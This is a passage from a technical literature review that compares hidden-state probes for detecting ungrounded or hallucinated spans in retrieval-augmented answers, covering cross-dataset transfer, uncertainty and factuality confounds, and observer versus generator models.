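| The other two tasks together | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| None, tuned coin | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that their probes don't generalize, and the results on restaurant descriptions clearly support this. There, the dialogue probe does no better than a coin flip, and the news probe gets an F1 of 0.06, the same as flagging about 3% of the descriptions at random. On dialogue, transferred probes keep at most about a third of the in-task probe's advantage over a coin flip.

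On news summaries, however, the dialogue and restaurant probes keep 89% and 81% of the news probe's advantage, although neither was trained on news articles. Flagging every summary would score only about 0.44, so the probes must be distinguishing summaries with ungrounded content from those without it. The signal that transfers may be the model's uncertainty, since flagging summaries with a low average log-probability already scores 0.64.

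A misplaced threshold could explain the news probe's F1 of 0.06 on restaurants, as it could for the synthetic summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues report no AUROC that would rule this out.

Rathmayr and colleagues do report AUROC. They applied their RAGTruth probes without retraining to HaluEval, a collection of prepared correct and hallucinated answers.

| Task | RAGTruth | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
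| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| News summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | – | 0.682–0.804 |

They suggest that dialogue is hard because RAGTruth contains none, but this can't explain the loss on summaries, which RAGTruth does contain. Length could explain part of the strong result on questions if HaluEval's hallucinated answers are longer than its correct ones, because longer answers to RAGTruth's questions are more often ungrounded. Comparing hallucinated and correct answers of equal length would show whether it does.

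Transfer between HalluRAG and RAGTruth was worse. Ridder and Schilling's probes for Llama-2-7B scored between 50% and 55% in both directions. For Mistral-7B, they scored 55% to 57% when trained on HalluRAG and tested on RAGTruth, and 58% to 64% the other way round. The two datasets differ in topic, in prompt format and in what their labels mean, especially for refusals, so a probe that had learned HalluRAG's definition of hallucination perfectly could still lose accuracy on RAGTruth.

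O'Neill and colleagues report better transfer. A probe trained on one of their two news datasets performed almost as well on the other, while the F1 of a detector based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42. But GPT-4.1-mini generated the unsupported sentences in both datasets, using the same prompt. If its invented details have a recognizable style, the probe could be detecting that style in both datasets, whether or not it also detects missing support.

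Their ContraTales stories make such cues less useful, because a sentence like the one about the bald man's haircut is an error only in light of the earlier text. A probe trained on these stories had an F1 of 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 on news. O'Neill and colleagues take the ContraTales score as a sign that the probe detects more than artifacts of how the errors were written. The gap could equally mean that much of the news score comes from such artifacts, or the contradictions may be harder to detect because the model has to infer that bald men don't need haircuts. An answer-only score on both datasets would help separate these explanations.

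Training Gemma-2-9B further on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings and then refitting the probe raised the probe's F1 from 0.75 to 0.89. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as a sharper distinction between supported and unsupported statements. But if half of the dataset's 2,000 examples are correct, the model had trained on every correct ending, including those in the test set. The probe could then have scored well by detecting which endings the model had seen, without using the story.

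CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that transfer may fail because each probe learned confounds in its own dataset, or because the tasks share no common signal. If confounds are the cause, training on many tasks could force a probe to learn what the tasks have in common. Training on two tasks instead of one hardly helped in their table, but two tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right. A third possibility is that the model compares each answer with its source but represents the result differently for each task. A probe could then use the documents and still fail on other tasks. Testing the probe on its own task with changed documents would distinguish this possibility from a confound.

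### Changing the documents and keeping the answer

CH-Wang and colleagues' synthetic dialogue and restaurant data already contain such changes, so wording alone should not separate the two classes. The probes reached F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.99 on these data, which is among the best evidence that hidden states at the answer's tokens carry information from the documents.

The scores still don't prove that the probe compares the answer with its source, because the altered sources may be recognizable by themselves. For example, one sentence calls Elvis little known, and some restaurant records are missing several attributes. Attention can carry information about such oddities into the answer's hidden states, and a probe could then flag any answer that follows an odd source.

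A design with two documents and two answers removes both shortcuts. For the hurricane forecast, it would look like this:

| | "six to nine hurricanes" | "six to 11 hurricanes" |
|---|---|---|
| Article forecasts six to nine | Grounded | Ungrounded |
| Article edited to forecast six to 11 | Ungrounded | Grounded |

Each answer is grounded once and ungrounded once, and so is each article's continuation. Let $s(d, a)$ be the probe's score before the sigmoid, and let answer $a_1$ match document $d_1$ and answer $a_2$ match $d_2$. The effect of the comparison is

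$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(d_1,a_2) + s(d_2,a_1) - s(d_1,a_1) - s(d_2,a_2)\big]$

If the score were the sum of one term that depends on the answer and another that depends on the document, the terms would cancel and $I$ would be zero. A positive $I$ means that the probe gives mismatched pairs higher scores because of how the answer and document relate, beyond the effect of either text alone. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the hidden-state values, so the language model must have already combined information from the two texts.

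The edits should be small, because if the whole article were replaced with an unrelated one, a probe could detect the ungrounded summary from the lack of shared words. There is some reason to suspect this kind of shortcut. When O'Neill and colleagues ran their probe on a million stretches of ordinary text, repetitive passages, such as quoted forum posts and formulaic technical writing, consistently scored lowest. A faithful summary also repeats its source, so the probe may partly measure repetition. An answer-only control would not reveal this, because detecting the repetition requires the source.

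The same method would work for organic errors, which the answer-only audit leaves out. An editor could take a summary in which a model wrote "11" by mistake and change the relevant forecast in the article to match. If the probe detects missing support, its score at "11" should then fall while the scores of the surrounding words stay about the same. If the score at "11" stays high, the probe is probably responding to the number or to something else in the answer. Each edit takes some care because the forecast may appear more than once in the article, but a few hundred edits would be enough for a test set.

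### Comparing hidden states with and without documents

CORTEX, a detector by Furumai and colleagues, processes the answer twice, with and without the documents. It uses the change in each token's hidden state between the two passes, along with a second vector that leaves out the change passed on by earlier answer tokens, and then smooths the scores.

The table shows PR-AUC for tokens in RAGTruth's question-answering task, where chance is roughly 0.05. Furumai and colleagues also smoothed the scores of two rival detectors with the same smoothing parameter.

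| Detector | Smoothing | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron on ordinary hidden states | No | 0.389 | 0.418 | 0.403 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | No | 0.427 | 0.458 | 0.424 |
| CORTEX | No | 0.518 | 0.534 | 0.486 |
| Perceptron on ordinary hidden states | Yes | 0.491 | 0.508 | 0.497 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Yes | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.526 |
| CORTEX | Yes | 0.569 | 0.594 | 0.547 |

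CORTEX has the highest PR-AUC in every column, with or without smoothing. When all the detectors use smoothing, it leads the better rival by 0.02 to 0.09. Its AUROC (0.924 to 0.937) is about the same as that of the smoothed autoencoder features (0.927 to 0.930). On HalluRAG, those features have a higher PR-AUC than CORTEX with two of the three observers.

For Qwen3-8B, the plain difference between the hidden states had a PR-AUC of 0.473. Adding the second vector raised this to 0.534, and smoothing raised it to 0.594. The plain difference scored only 0.055 higher than the perceptron on ordinary hidden states, and that comparison also changes the layer, since CORTEX uses the final layer and the perceptron uses an intermediate one.

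Subtraction would remove the effect of wording completely if a hidden state were the sum of an answer part and a document part:

$(\mathbf{u}_i + \mathbf{v}_i) - \mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{v}_i$

where $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the state of token $i$ without documents and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is what the documents add. But $\mathbf{v}_i$ can itself depend on the token. Documents probably change the hidden state at a name or a number in a different way than at "the", whether or not the answer is grounded. The difference may therefore still identify the kind of word, and a perceptron could learn which kinds are often wrong.

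An example from Furumai and colleagues has the same ambiguity. An answer adds advice that isn't in the passages, and CORTEX gives that advice high scores. They interpret this as CORTEX detecting missing support, which would be the right behavior for a customer-service system limited to approved documents. But unsupported advice can also be recognizable from its wording.

The CORTEX paper doesn't report an answer-only control, although the method already computes the hidden states needed for one. Training the same perceptron on the states from the run without documents would show how much of the score can come from the question and answer alone. Running CORTEX on answers with edited documents would then test whether the rest of its score depends on the evidence.

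## Is the probe measuring uncertainty or factual error instead?

A probe's score can change with the documents even if the probe measures uncertainty rather than missing support. If a price list leaves out the delivery fee, a model asked about delivery has to guess, and its next-token probabilities spread over many amounts. Adding the fee to the list concentrates the probabilities on that amount. A probe for uncertainty would therefore flag the fee only when the list omits it, as a detector of missing support should.

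### Three properties that often coincide

When a model guesses a fee, it is uncertain, the fee is probably wrong, and the documents don't support it. A probe for any one of these properties would flag the fee. The table lists cases in which the properties don't all occur together and shows what each kind of probe should output. We assume that the model gave its words a high probability in every case except the guessed fee and the choice of wording.

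| Case | Uncertainty probe | Factuality probe | Groundedness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price list omits the delivery fee, and the model guesses wrong | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| The model adds that a Nubian goat is a British breed, which is true but not in the source | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| An article wrongly puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the summary repeats it | No flag | Flag | No flag |
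| The same article puts the tower in Rome, but the summary says Paris | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| The article gives the right date, and the model writes a wrong one from memory | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| The documents support the claim, but several wordings are equally likely | Flag | No flag | No flag |

A factuality probe often can't produce the output shown in the table. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that without supporting text, a probe can only detect a mismatch between a statement and what the model's weights stored during training. Such a probe therefore works only for well-known facts that change slowly, and a company's delivery fee is neither well known nor stable.

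### Comparisons with output uncertainty

CH-Wang and colleagues compared their probes with a simple measure of uncertainty, the average log-probability that Llama-2-13B gave to the tokens of its own answer:

$\dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid u, x_{<i})$

where $u$ is the prompt and $x_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token. They flagged answers with a low average. The table gives answer-level F1.

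| | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned coin | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Log-probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Best probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Log-probability's share of the probe's advantage over the coin | 66% | 13% | 5% |

Uncertainty could account for much of what the probe detects on news summaries, but log-probability is almost useless on restaurant descriptions, even though the sampling method should have helped it. The researchers drew each token from the two most likely options, so some errors probably arose because the draw picked the less likely one.

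However, averaging log-probability over the whole answer can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose one wrong number in a 40-token answer has a probability of 0.2 and every other token has 0.9. The average log-probability is −0.14. A correct answer in which every token has a probability of 0.85 averages −0.16, so it looks less certain than the answer with the error. A probe that detected uncertainty at single tokens could therefore beat this baseline easily.

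Parchiev and colleagues made a similar comparison on SQuAD 2.0, using answers that Qwen3-4B wrote itself. The average entropy of the model's next-token predictions had an AUROC of 0.674, and a combination of several uncertainty scores reached 0.690. The three probes scored between 0.740 and 0.784. Some of the gap may come from training alone, because the probes learned from labeled answers and the individual uncertainty scores used no labels.

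Parchiev and colleagues left out uncertainty scores on RAGTruth because Qwen3-4B had not written the answers, and its uncertainty corresponds poorly to that of the original generators. Probes on Qwen3-4B's hidden states still scored between 0.765 and 0.880 on this dataset. These probes can't be measuring the generators' uncertainty directly, but they could be measuring how unexpected the answer is to Qwen3-4B, since it computes a probability for every token it processes, including tokens it didn't write.

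### Why a higher score doesn't show independence

A probe can beat log-probability by measuring the same uncertainty more accurately. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* cautions that a token's probability may be low only because the model could have expressed the same meaning in other words. In an answer that states a fee, the hidden state might separate uncertainty about the amount from uncertainty about whether to write "costs" or "is".

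Suppose that a model's uncertainty about meaning follows bell curves of equal width for grounded and ungrounded answers, and that an exact measure of it would have an AUROC of $A$. If an output score is this uncertainty plus random noise, its AUROC is

$A_{\text{output}} = \Phi\big(\rho\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the uncertainty within each class. With $A = 0.784$ and $\rho = 0.63$, the output score has an AUROC of 0.690. These are the two values that Parchiev and colleagues found, so a probe that measured only uncertainty could produce the whole gap.

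A better test asks what the hidden states add once the token probabilities are known. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for a different target, the confidence that a model states in words. It summarizes the answer's log-probabilities in six ways and calculates

$R^2_{\text{unique}} = \max(0,\; R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{base}})$

where $R^2_{\text{base}}$ is the share of variance that the log-probabilities explain and $R^2_{\text{both}}$ is the share they explain together with the activations. For ungrounded spans, a researcher could fit one classifier on log-probabilities and another on log-probabilities and hidden states, then compare their AUROCs on new answers.

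If the hidden states added nothing, the probe would probably just be measuring token probability with extra computation. A gain is harder to interpret. The probe in the example above measures only uncertainty by construction, yet adding its score would raise AUROC from 0.690 to 0.784. Token probability is a noisy measure of uncertainty, so controlling for it doesn't fully control for uncertainty. The baseline should therefore also include better measures, such as agreement among several sampled answers.

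### Testing on confident errors

Testing only on errors that the model made with high certainty leaves less room for uncertainty to explain the probe's score. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) showed that models make such errors even when they can give the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) studied these errors further in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trivia questions without documents. It selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then put them in other prompts and looked for errors. The models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty.

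Some existing methods for reducing errors worked well on average but did disproportionately badly on confident errors. A method using probes trained on confident errors did 1% to 5% better than the general-purpose methods. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about error beyond the model's uncertainty. However, the improvement is small, and an error in this study is any answer that differs from the reference answer, whether or not a document supports it.

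RAGTruth would allow a version of this test with documents. Mistral-7B and the Llama-2 models generated many of its answers, and forced decoding recovers the probability they assigned to each token. A researcher could keep only the tokens with a probability above 0.9 and score the probe on those. If the AUROC stayed near its usual level, next-token uncertainty could not be the main explanation. The cut-off has to apply to both grounded and ungrounded tokens. If it applied only to the ungrounded ones, they would have a higher probability than the average grounded token, and a probe that measured only uncertainty would probably score below 0.5.

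The later tokens of a span already provide a partial test. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), Snel and Oh scored entropy, perplexity and token probability separately at each position in a span. According to Itkin, entropy performed close to chance after the first token. Gupta and Buscaldi's perceptron had an AUROC of 0.716 on later tokens, so it seems to use more than the entropy at the current token. However, the two results come from different data, and attention could carry information about the first token's uncertainty to the rest of the span.

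### How far uncertainty alone can go

A detector that uses nothing except output uncertainty can do well at detecting missing documents. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, average the entropy of the most likely next tokens over the answer:

$\mathrm{EPR} = -\dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,j}\log_2 p_{k,j}$

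where $p_{k,j}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token at step $j$, and $K$ is 15. A second version learns a weight for each rank $k$ and adds the largest contribution at each rank, so one very uncertain token can raise the score of a long answer. They trained it on trivia questions without documents.

The next test used 50 questions written about an 81-page annual report. Four models answered each question with and without the relevant pages, and the detector had to identify the answers written without the pages. The unweighted average had an AUROC between 0.731 and 0.910, depending on the model, and the trained version scored between 0.818 and 0.936.

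These scores are similar to those of many grounding probes, although the detector learned nothing about documents. With 50 answers in each group, each score has a margin of error of about 0.08. The task may also be easier than finding a wrong detail in a supported answer, because a model without the pages has to guess, decline or answer from memory. Moslonka and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors made with high certainty and can flag uncertainty about style, especially at the start of an answer.

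Some researchers train probes to measure uncertainty on purpose. Semantic entropy requires sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing

$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log_2 p(c)$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. If half the answers give a fee of £20 and half give £25, $H$ is 1 bit. If they all give £20 in different words, $H$ is 0, even though each wording may have a low probability. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this quantity from a single answer's hidden states, which avoids the sampling. These probes generalized better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct.

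Kossen and colleagues could also predict semantic entropy before the model generated any of the answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which compares probes with output confidence and entropy in seven models, identifies this early availability as the advantage that only probes have. A signal this early can be used to estimate the risk of an error, but it can't show that a particular word lacks support. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe at the same position performed near chance, but it used an observer, which doesn't have the generator's uncertainty.

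Rathmayr and colleagues list RAGTruth results from an earlier paper by Sun and colleagues. A semantic entropy probe had an AUROC of 0.809, and SAPLMA, which was designed to classify statements as true or false, had 0.803. If Sun and colleagues kept the probes' original training targets, uncertainty and truth predict missing support about equally well. If they retrained both probes on RAGTruth's labels, the scores compare the probes' designs rather than their original targets.

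### Contradicting and unsupported spans

CH-Wang and colleagues found that unsupported content is easier to detect than contradicting content at every layer, but this result comes from synthetic summaries, in which people had edited the text to introduce errors.

If the probe measures uncertainty, we would expect this result for errors that a model makes itself. When the article doesn't contain a detail, the model has to guess, and its probabilities are likely to spread out. A contradiction may come from misreading the article, which the model can do with high certainty. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest the same two causes.

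The prediction is less clear for edited summaries, because Llama didn't choose the words. Suppose an editor changes "nine hurricanes" to "11 hurricanes". The article makes "nine" very likely, so the entropy before the number is low and "11" is unlikely. A probe for entropy would miss this error, while a probe for unexpected words should find it easily. At an unsupported addition, the article leaves many continuations open, so entropy is high and no single word is very surprising. The result therefore fits a probe for entropy better than one for unexpected words.

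If the probe measures groundedness, it could detect contradictions either more or less easily than unsupported additions. A contradiction gives the model a specific passage to compare with the answer, which could make it easier to detect. But a contradicting sentence also shares most of its content with that passage. "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" uses a name, an animal and a purchase from the source, so it may look mostly supported. The sentence about British goat breeds shares much less with the source.

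Unsupported content is also more common, which could explain part of the difference. Suppose half the summaries are grounded and each of the others has one type of error, with unsupported content 1.8 times as common as contradicting content. If each type is scored against the same grounded summaries, a detector that finds 80% of each type and wrongly flags 10% of grounded summaries would have an F1 of 0.82 on unsupported content and 0.77 on contradicting content. Using AUROC instead of F1 would remove this effect. Comparing spans with similar log-probabilities would then show whether unsupported content is still easier to detect when token probability can't explain it.

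### Probes trained on factual errors

Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on a different question, whether a name, date or citation is correct according to the web. They gave models no documents and asked for long, detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labeled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

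The linear probe uses the hidden states at 95% of the model's depth, and an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. A second version also trains adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the language model. The table compares the AUROC of both with that of the best of three uncertainty measures: entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy. LongFact and HealthBench require long answers, TriviaQA requires short ones, and MATH contains mathematical problems.

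| Test set and model | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
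| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, both probes score well above the entropy measures. With the 8B model, however, simple entropy beats the linear probe on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy narrowly beats it on MATH. Uncertainty and factual error overlap so much in short answers that a high score there is weak evidence of which one a probe detects. The adapters raise every score, but they change the hidden states the probe uses.

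The labels contain many errors. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labeling method found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If the test labels had the same error rates and the mistakes were random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC below 0.83. The probes with adapters reach about 0.90 on long answers. Either the labels are more accurate on ordinary answers, or the probes have learned some of the labeling mistakes. Counting "insufficient information" as a hallucination could produce mistakes that a probe can learn, because obscure names tend to get this label.

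More accurate labels would still not measure groundedness. The web search would support the sentence about the Nubian goat, even though the source doesn't. If an assistant correctly repeated a £20 fee from a private price list, the search would find nothing, and the fee would count as a hallucination. Obeso and colleagues state that they don't explicitly target text that contradicts supplied material. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) also predicts factuality from hidden states, in models with up to 405 billion parameters, so the same distinction between factuality and groundedness applies.

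Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on question-answering data labeled by whether each answer was correct, so testing them on RAGTruth comes close to testing a factuality probe on grounded data. The probes' AUROC on RAGTruth was only 0.642 to 0.723. Answer length alone scores 0.664 on the same data, so this modest transfer is weak evidence that factual error and missing support share a signal.

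CH-Wang and colleagues' data provide better evidence that the probe isn't measuring factual error. In their synthetic dialogue set, a reply about Elvis's fame stays true when the source sentence changes, so a probe for factual error should give it the same score both times. The probe trained on these data had an F1 of 0.95.

General knowledge also helps little with the restaurant descriptions that Llama wrote. In the examples, a restaurant called The Wrestlers has high prices in one record and charges less than £20 in another. The right price depends on the record in the prompt, so a model can't have memorized it. The probe had an F1 of 0.90 on these descriptions, while log-probability scored barely above the coin-flip baseline. Neither factual error nor average output uncertainty explains the probe's score on this task, though typical wording or uncertainty at single tokens might.

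### Conflict between memory and documents

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes ProbeRAG, a system that instead probes whether a document conflicts with what the model learned in training. GPT-4o first splits the retrieved text into single statements, and the system keeps those most similar to the question. It then runs each one through the frozen model, and a small classifier predicts from the hidden state whether the statement agrees or conflicts with what the model learned.

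The training data come from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing methods that edit a model's knowledge. It pairs facts with conflicting edited versions. Across three models, the probes were 97% to 98% accurate on MQuAKE and 80% to 89% accurate on three question-answering datasets with conflicting documents.

This probe can't detect whether an answer is grounded, because its input doesn't include the answer. When a retrieved statement conflicts with the model's memory, the answer is grounded if the model repeats the statement and ungrounded if it answers from memory. A conflict therefore only indicates that an ungrounded answer is more likely. ProbeRAG uses the prediction to mark conflicting statements and trains the model to give them more attention. On FaithEval, one of the three datasets, Llama-3.1-8B's answers had an F1 of 0.744 with the standard probe and 0.603 with a random one.

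The probe may instead be detecting factual error. An edited fact usually conflicts with the model's memory because it is false, so falsehood and conflict with memory tend to occur together in the probe's training data. True statements that are newer than the model's training data, or that correct something the model learned wrongly, would help separate the two.

ConFiQA, another of the three datasets, would also make a good test for a groundedness probe because it contains passages with altered facts. An answer that follows such a passage is grounded but false, while the original answer is true but ungrounded. A researcher could run both answers through the model with the altered passage and measure how well the probe detects the ungrounded one. The false answer is always the grounded one, so a probe that detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.15 on this test. Repeating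 the test on pairs in which the model gave both answers similar probabilities would also limit the influence of uncertainty.

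## Does the signal belong to the model that wrote the answer, and does the model act on it?

When Llama-2-13B wrote "six to 11 hurricanes", its hidden states may have encoded that it was departing from the article. Or the mismatch might be detectable in the hidden states of any competent model that processes the article and the summary. An observer probe needs only the second possibility to be true. The title question of CH-Wang and colleagues' paper, whether models know they are making things up, concerns the first possibility.

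Forced decoding reproduces the generator's hidden states from the text alone, so those states depend only on the text and the model's weights. They hold no separate record of why the model produced "11". Any advantage the generator has over an observer must come from its weights, which determine what facts it can recall, which continuations it makes likely, and what errors it makes when processing an article.

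If the signal depends on the generator's own weights, a probe on the generator should beat a probe on an equally capable observer, and an observer from the same model family should beat an unrelated one. If the signal comes from comparing the answer with the article, the generator should have no advantage. An observer might even do better, because the generator probably repeats its misreading of the article when it processes its answer again.

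A clean test would have two models write answers and then have both process both sets. Let $A_{r,g}$ be the AUROC of a probe on model $r$ for answers written by model $g$. The advantage of probing the model that wrote the answer is

$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{1,1} - A_{2,1}) + (A_{2,2} - A_{1,2})\big]$

Suppose model 1 scores 0.90 on its own answers and 0.88 on model 2's, while model 2 scores 0.86 on its own and 0.84 on model 1's. Model 1 is better on both sets, but $D$ is still 0.02 because each model does slightly better on its own answers than expected from its general ability.

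### Observers compared with generators

CH-Wang and colleagues probed the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2 on answers written by the 13B version. They found no statistically significant difference in detection between the three sizes, so the 13B model had no clear advantage on its own answers. But the three models belong to one family and probably have similar knowledge and tendencies, so a signal that depended on Llama-2's particular weaknesses could appear in all of them.

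In O'Neill and colleagues' study, the observer, Google's Gemma-2, processed news sentences that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had written. The probes' near-perfect scores on news show that an unrelated model's hidden states are enough to detect errors of this kind. However, GPT-4.1-mini invented the details on request. When a model instead misreads an article, an observer may misread it too.

Singh and colleagues studied natural errors using seven observer models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of which had written any of the RAGTruth answers. Their best AUROCs ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837, and the smallest model scored 0.825. This suggests that the observer needs little ability, but the detectors differ less than the observers do, because each detector also receives word overlap, answer length and the score of a separate hallucination detector, none of which depends on the observer.

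Gupta and Buscaldi directly compared a generator, Mistral-7B, with an observer, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. They trained the same five classifiers on each model's hidden states and tested them on Mistral's RAGTruth answers. The table gives PR-AUC for onset tokens, where chance is 0.005.

| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 |
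| BiLSTM and CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM, attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT and CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

SmolLM2 leads with the three classifiers that use a CRF, and Mistral leads with the other two. With 57 onsets and one random seed, none of these differences is reliable. Gupta and Buscaldi treat the comparison as a control for ability because the observer is smaller than the generator, but SmolLM2 is also newer, and size is a poor measure of ability across model generations. Mistral's hidden states are also longer vectors, so its classifiers have more weights to overfit. Among Rathmayr and colleagues' Qwen observers, overfitting alone was enough to put the smallest model first.

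Their other results favor observers more clearly. On SmolLM2's own answers, which contain 265 onsets, they tried three observers: a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gemma-2-2B, and Gemma 4 E2B. Onset F1 was higher with the observer's states than with SmolLM2's in 14 of 15 comparisons. Ogasa and Arase's attention-based method also had a higher onset PR-AUC with Gemma-2-2B's attention (0.407) than with SmolLM2's (0.371). Gupta and Buscaldi acknowledge that these observers are generally more capable than SmolLM2, so the results show that greater capability can outweigh any advantage of using the model that wrote the answer, but not that there is no such advantage. Calculating $D$ would require one more run, with Mistral processing SmolLM2's answers.

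Rathmayr and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not probe any generator's own hidden states. Four of RAGTruth's six generators are open, so the test is possible for those. A rough substitute is to compare Rathmayr and colleagues' scores with those of RAGLens, a detector that Xiong and colleagues built from sparse autoencoder features. Xiong and colleagues tested RAGLens on 450 RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B using that model's own hidden states, and did the same for Llama-2-13B.

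| Answers written by | RAGLens, generator's own states | Rathmayr and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.841 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.916 |

Each AUROC has a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04, so the two detectors perform about equally well. Both do better on the 13B model's answers. Because the Qwen observer improves as much as own-state detection, the 13B model's errors are probably easier to detect from the text, rather than the larger Llama being better at monitoring itself. The comparison doesn't rule out a small advantage to reading the generator's own states, since Qwen2.5-14B is newer and larger than either generator and the two detectors work differently.

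### Leaving a generator out of training

An observer probe may still learn the habits of particular generators. If Mistral often makes errors after a certain phrase, a probe trained on Mistral's answers could learn that phrase and then fail on a new model. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by removing one generator's answers at a time from the training data.

Leaving a generator out of the training data had an average effect close to zero, whether or not the test prompts stayed in that data. For individual generators, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.027 with those prompts and from −0.018 to +0.013 without them. Rathmayr and colleagues kept the training set the same size by swapping in answers from other generators, and in a separate run, that swap alone changed AUROC by about 0.001. They conclude that a missing generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02, but they don't claim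 that there is no loss.

The bound applies to generators like the six in the data, three of which are Llama-2 models of different sizes. When Llama-2-13B is left out, the probe still trains on answers from the other two Llama-2 models. Mistral is the only generator in the set with no other model from its model family. A current model that makes fewer and subtler mistakes could be a harder case than any of the six.

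Xiong and colleagues tested a larger change by training RAGLens on RAGTruth, with Llama-2-7B as the observer, and applying it to AggreFact, a collection of summaries from older systems such as T5, BART and PEGASUS. AUROC was 0.802, compared with 0.833 for a detector trained on AggreFact. Training on AggreFact and testing on RAGTruth gave an AUROC of only 0.533. The generators change in both directions, so unfamiliar generators can't be the main reason the second transfer failed. Xiong and colleagues point instead to the variety of the training data, since RAGTruth covers three tasks and AggreFact covers only summarization.

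These tests show that an observer probe doesn't need to learn patterns specific to each generator. Because all the scores come from observers, the tests can't show whether the generator's own hidden states would have contained more information.

### What a model encodes and what it says when asked

If an observer's hidden states distinguish grounded from ungrounded answers, simply prompting the observer for a judgment might be enough. Rathmayr and colleagues gave each of their four observers the same documents, question and answer as before, asked whether the answer contained anything the documents did not support, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This also takes one pass through the model and uses the same weights, so the comparison changes only how the score is extracted.

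Xiong and colleagues made two similar comparisons. In one, the model reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. The other used P(True), which scores an answer by the probability the model assigns to it being true.

| Model | How researchers asked | Answers from | AUROC of the verdict | AUROC from internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Probability of "Yes" | Six generators | 0.661 | 0.879 |
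| Qwen2.5-14B | Probability of "Yes" | Six generators | 0.728 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probability of "Yes" | Six generators | 0.418 | 0.888 |
| Llama-2-7B | Step-by-step reasoning | Several generators | 0.484 | 0.881 |
| Llama-2-13B | Step-by-step reasoning | Several generators | 0.496 | 0.867 |
| Llama-2-7B | P(True) | The model itself | 0.709 | 0.841 |
| Llama-2-13B | P(True) | The model itself | 0.850 | 0.896 |

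The internal states do better in every comparison, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that models "know more than they tell". But the size of the gap depends heavily on how the model is asked. For Llama-2-13B, the gap is 0.371 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.046 with P(True). The two rows use different test answers, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A plain yes or no also loses information because it can't rank the doubtful cases. Its AUROC is the average of the share of ungrounded answers it flags and the share of grounded answers it passes.

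Rathmayr and colleagues used one prompt and did not tune it for any model, so they treat the verdict scores as lower bounds. Llama-3.1-8B's result supports this. Its AUROC of 0.418 over 2,700 answers is too far below 0.5 to be chance, so its "Yes" scores carried some information, but in the wrong direction. Reversing them would give 0.582. Qwen2.5-3B almost never preferred "Yes", which gave it an F1 of 0.239 at the usual threshold but would not by itself lower its AUROC.

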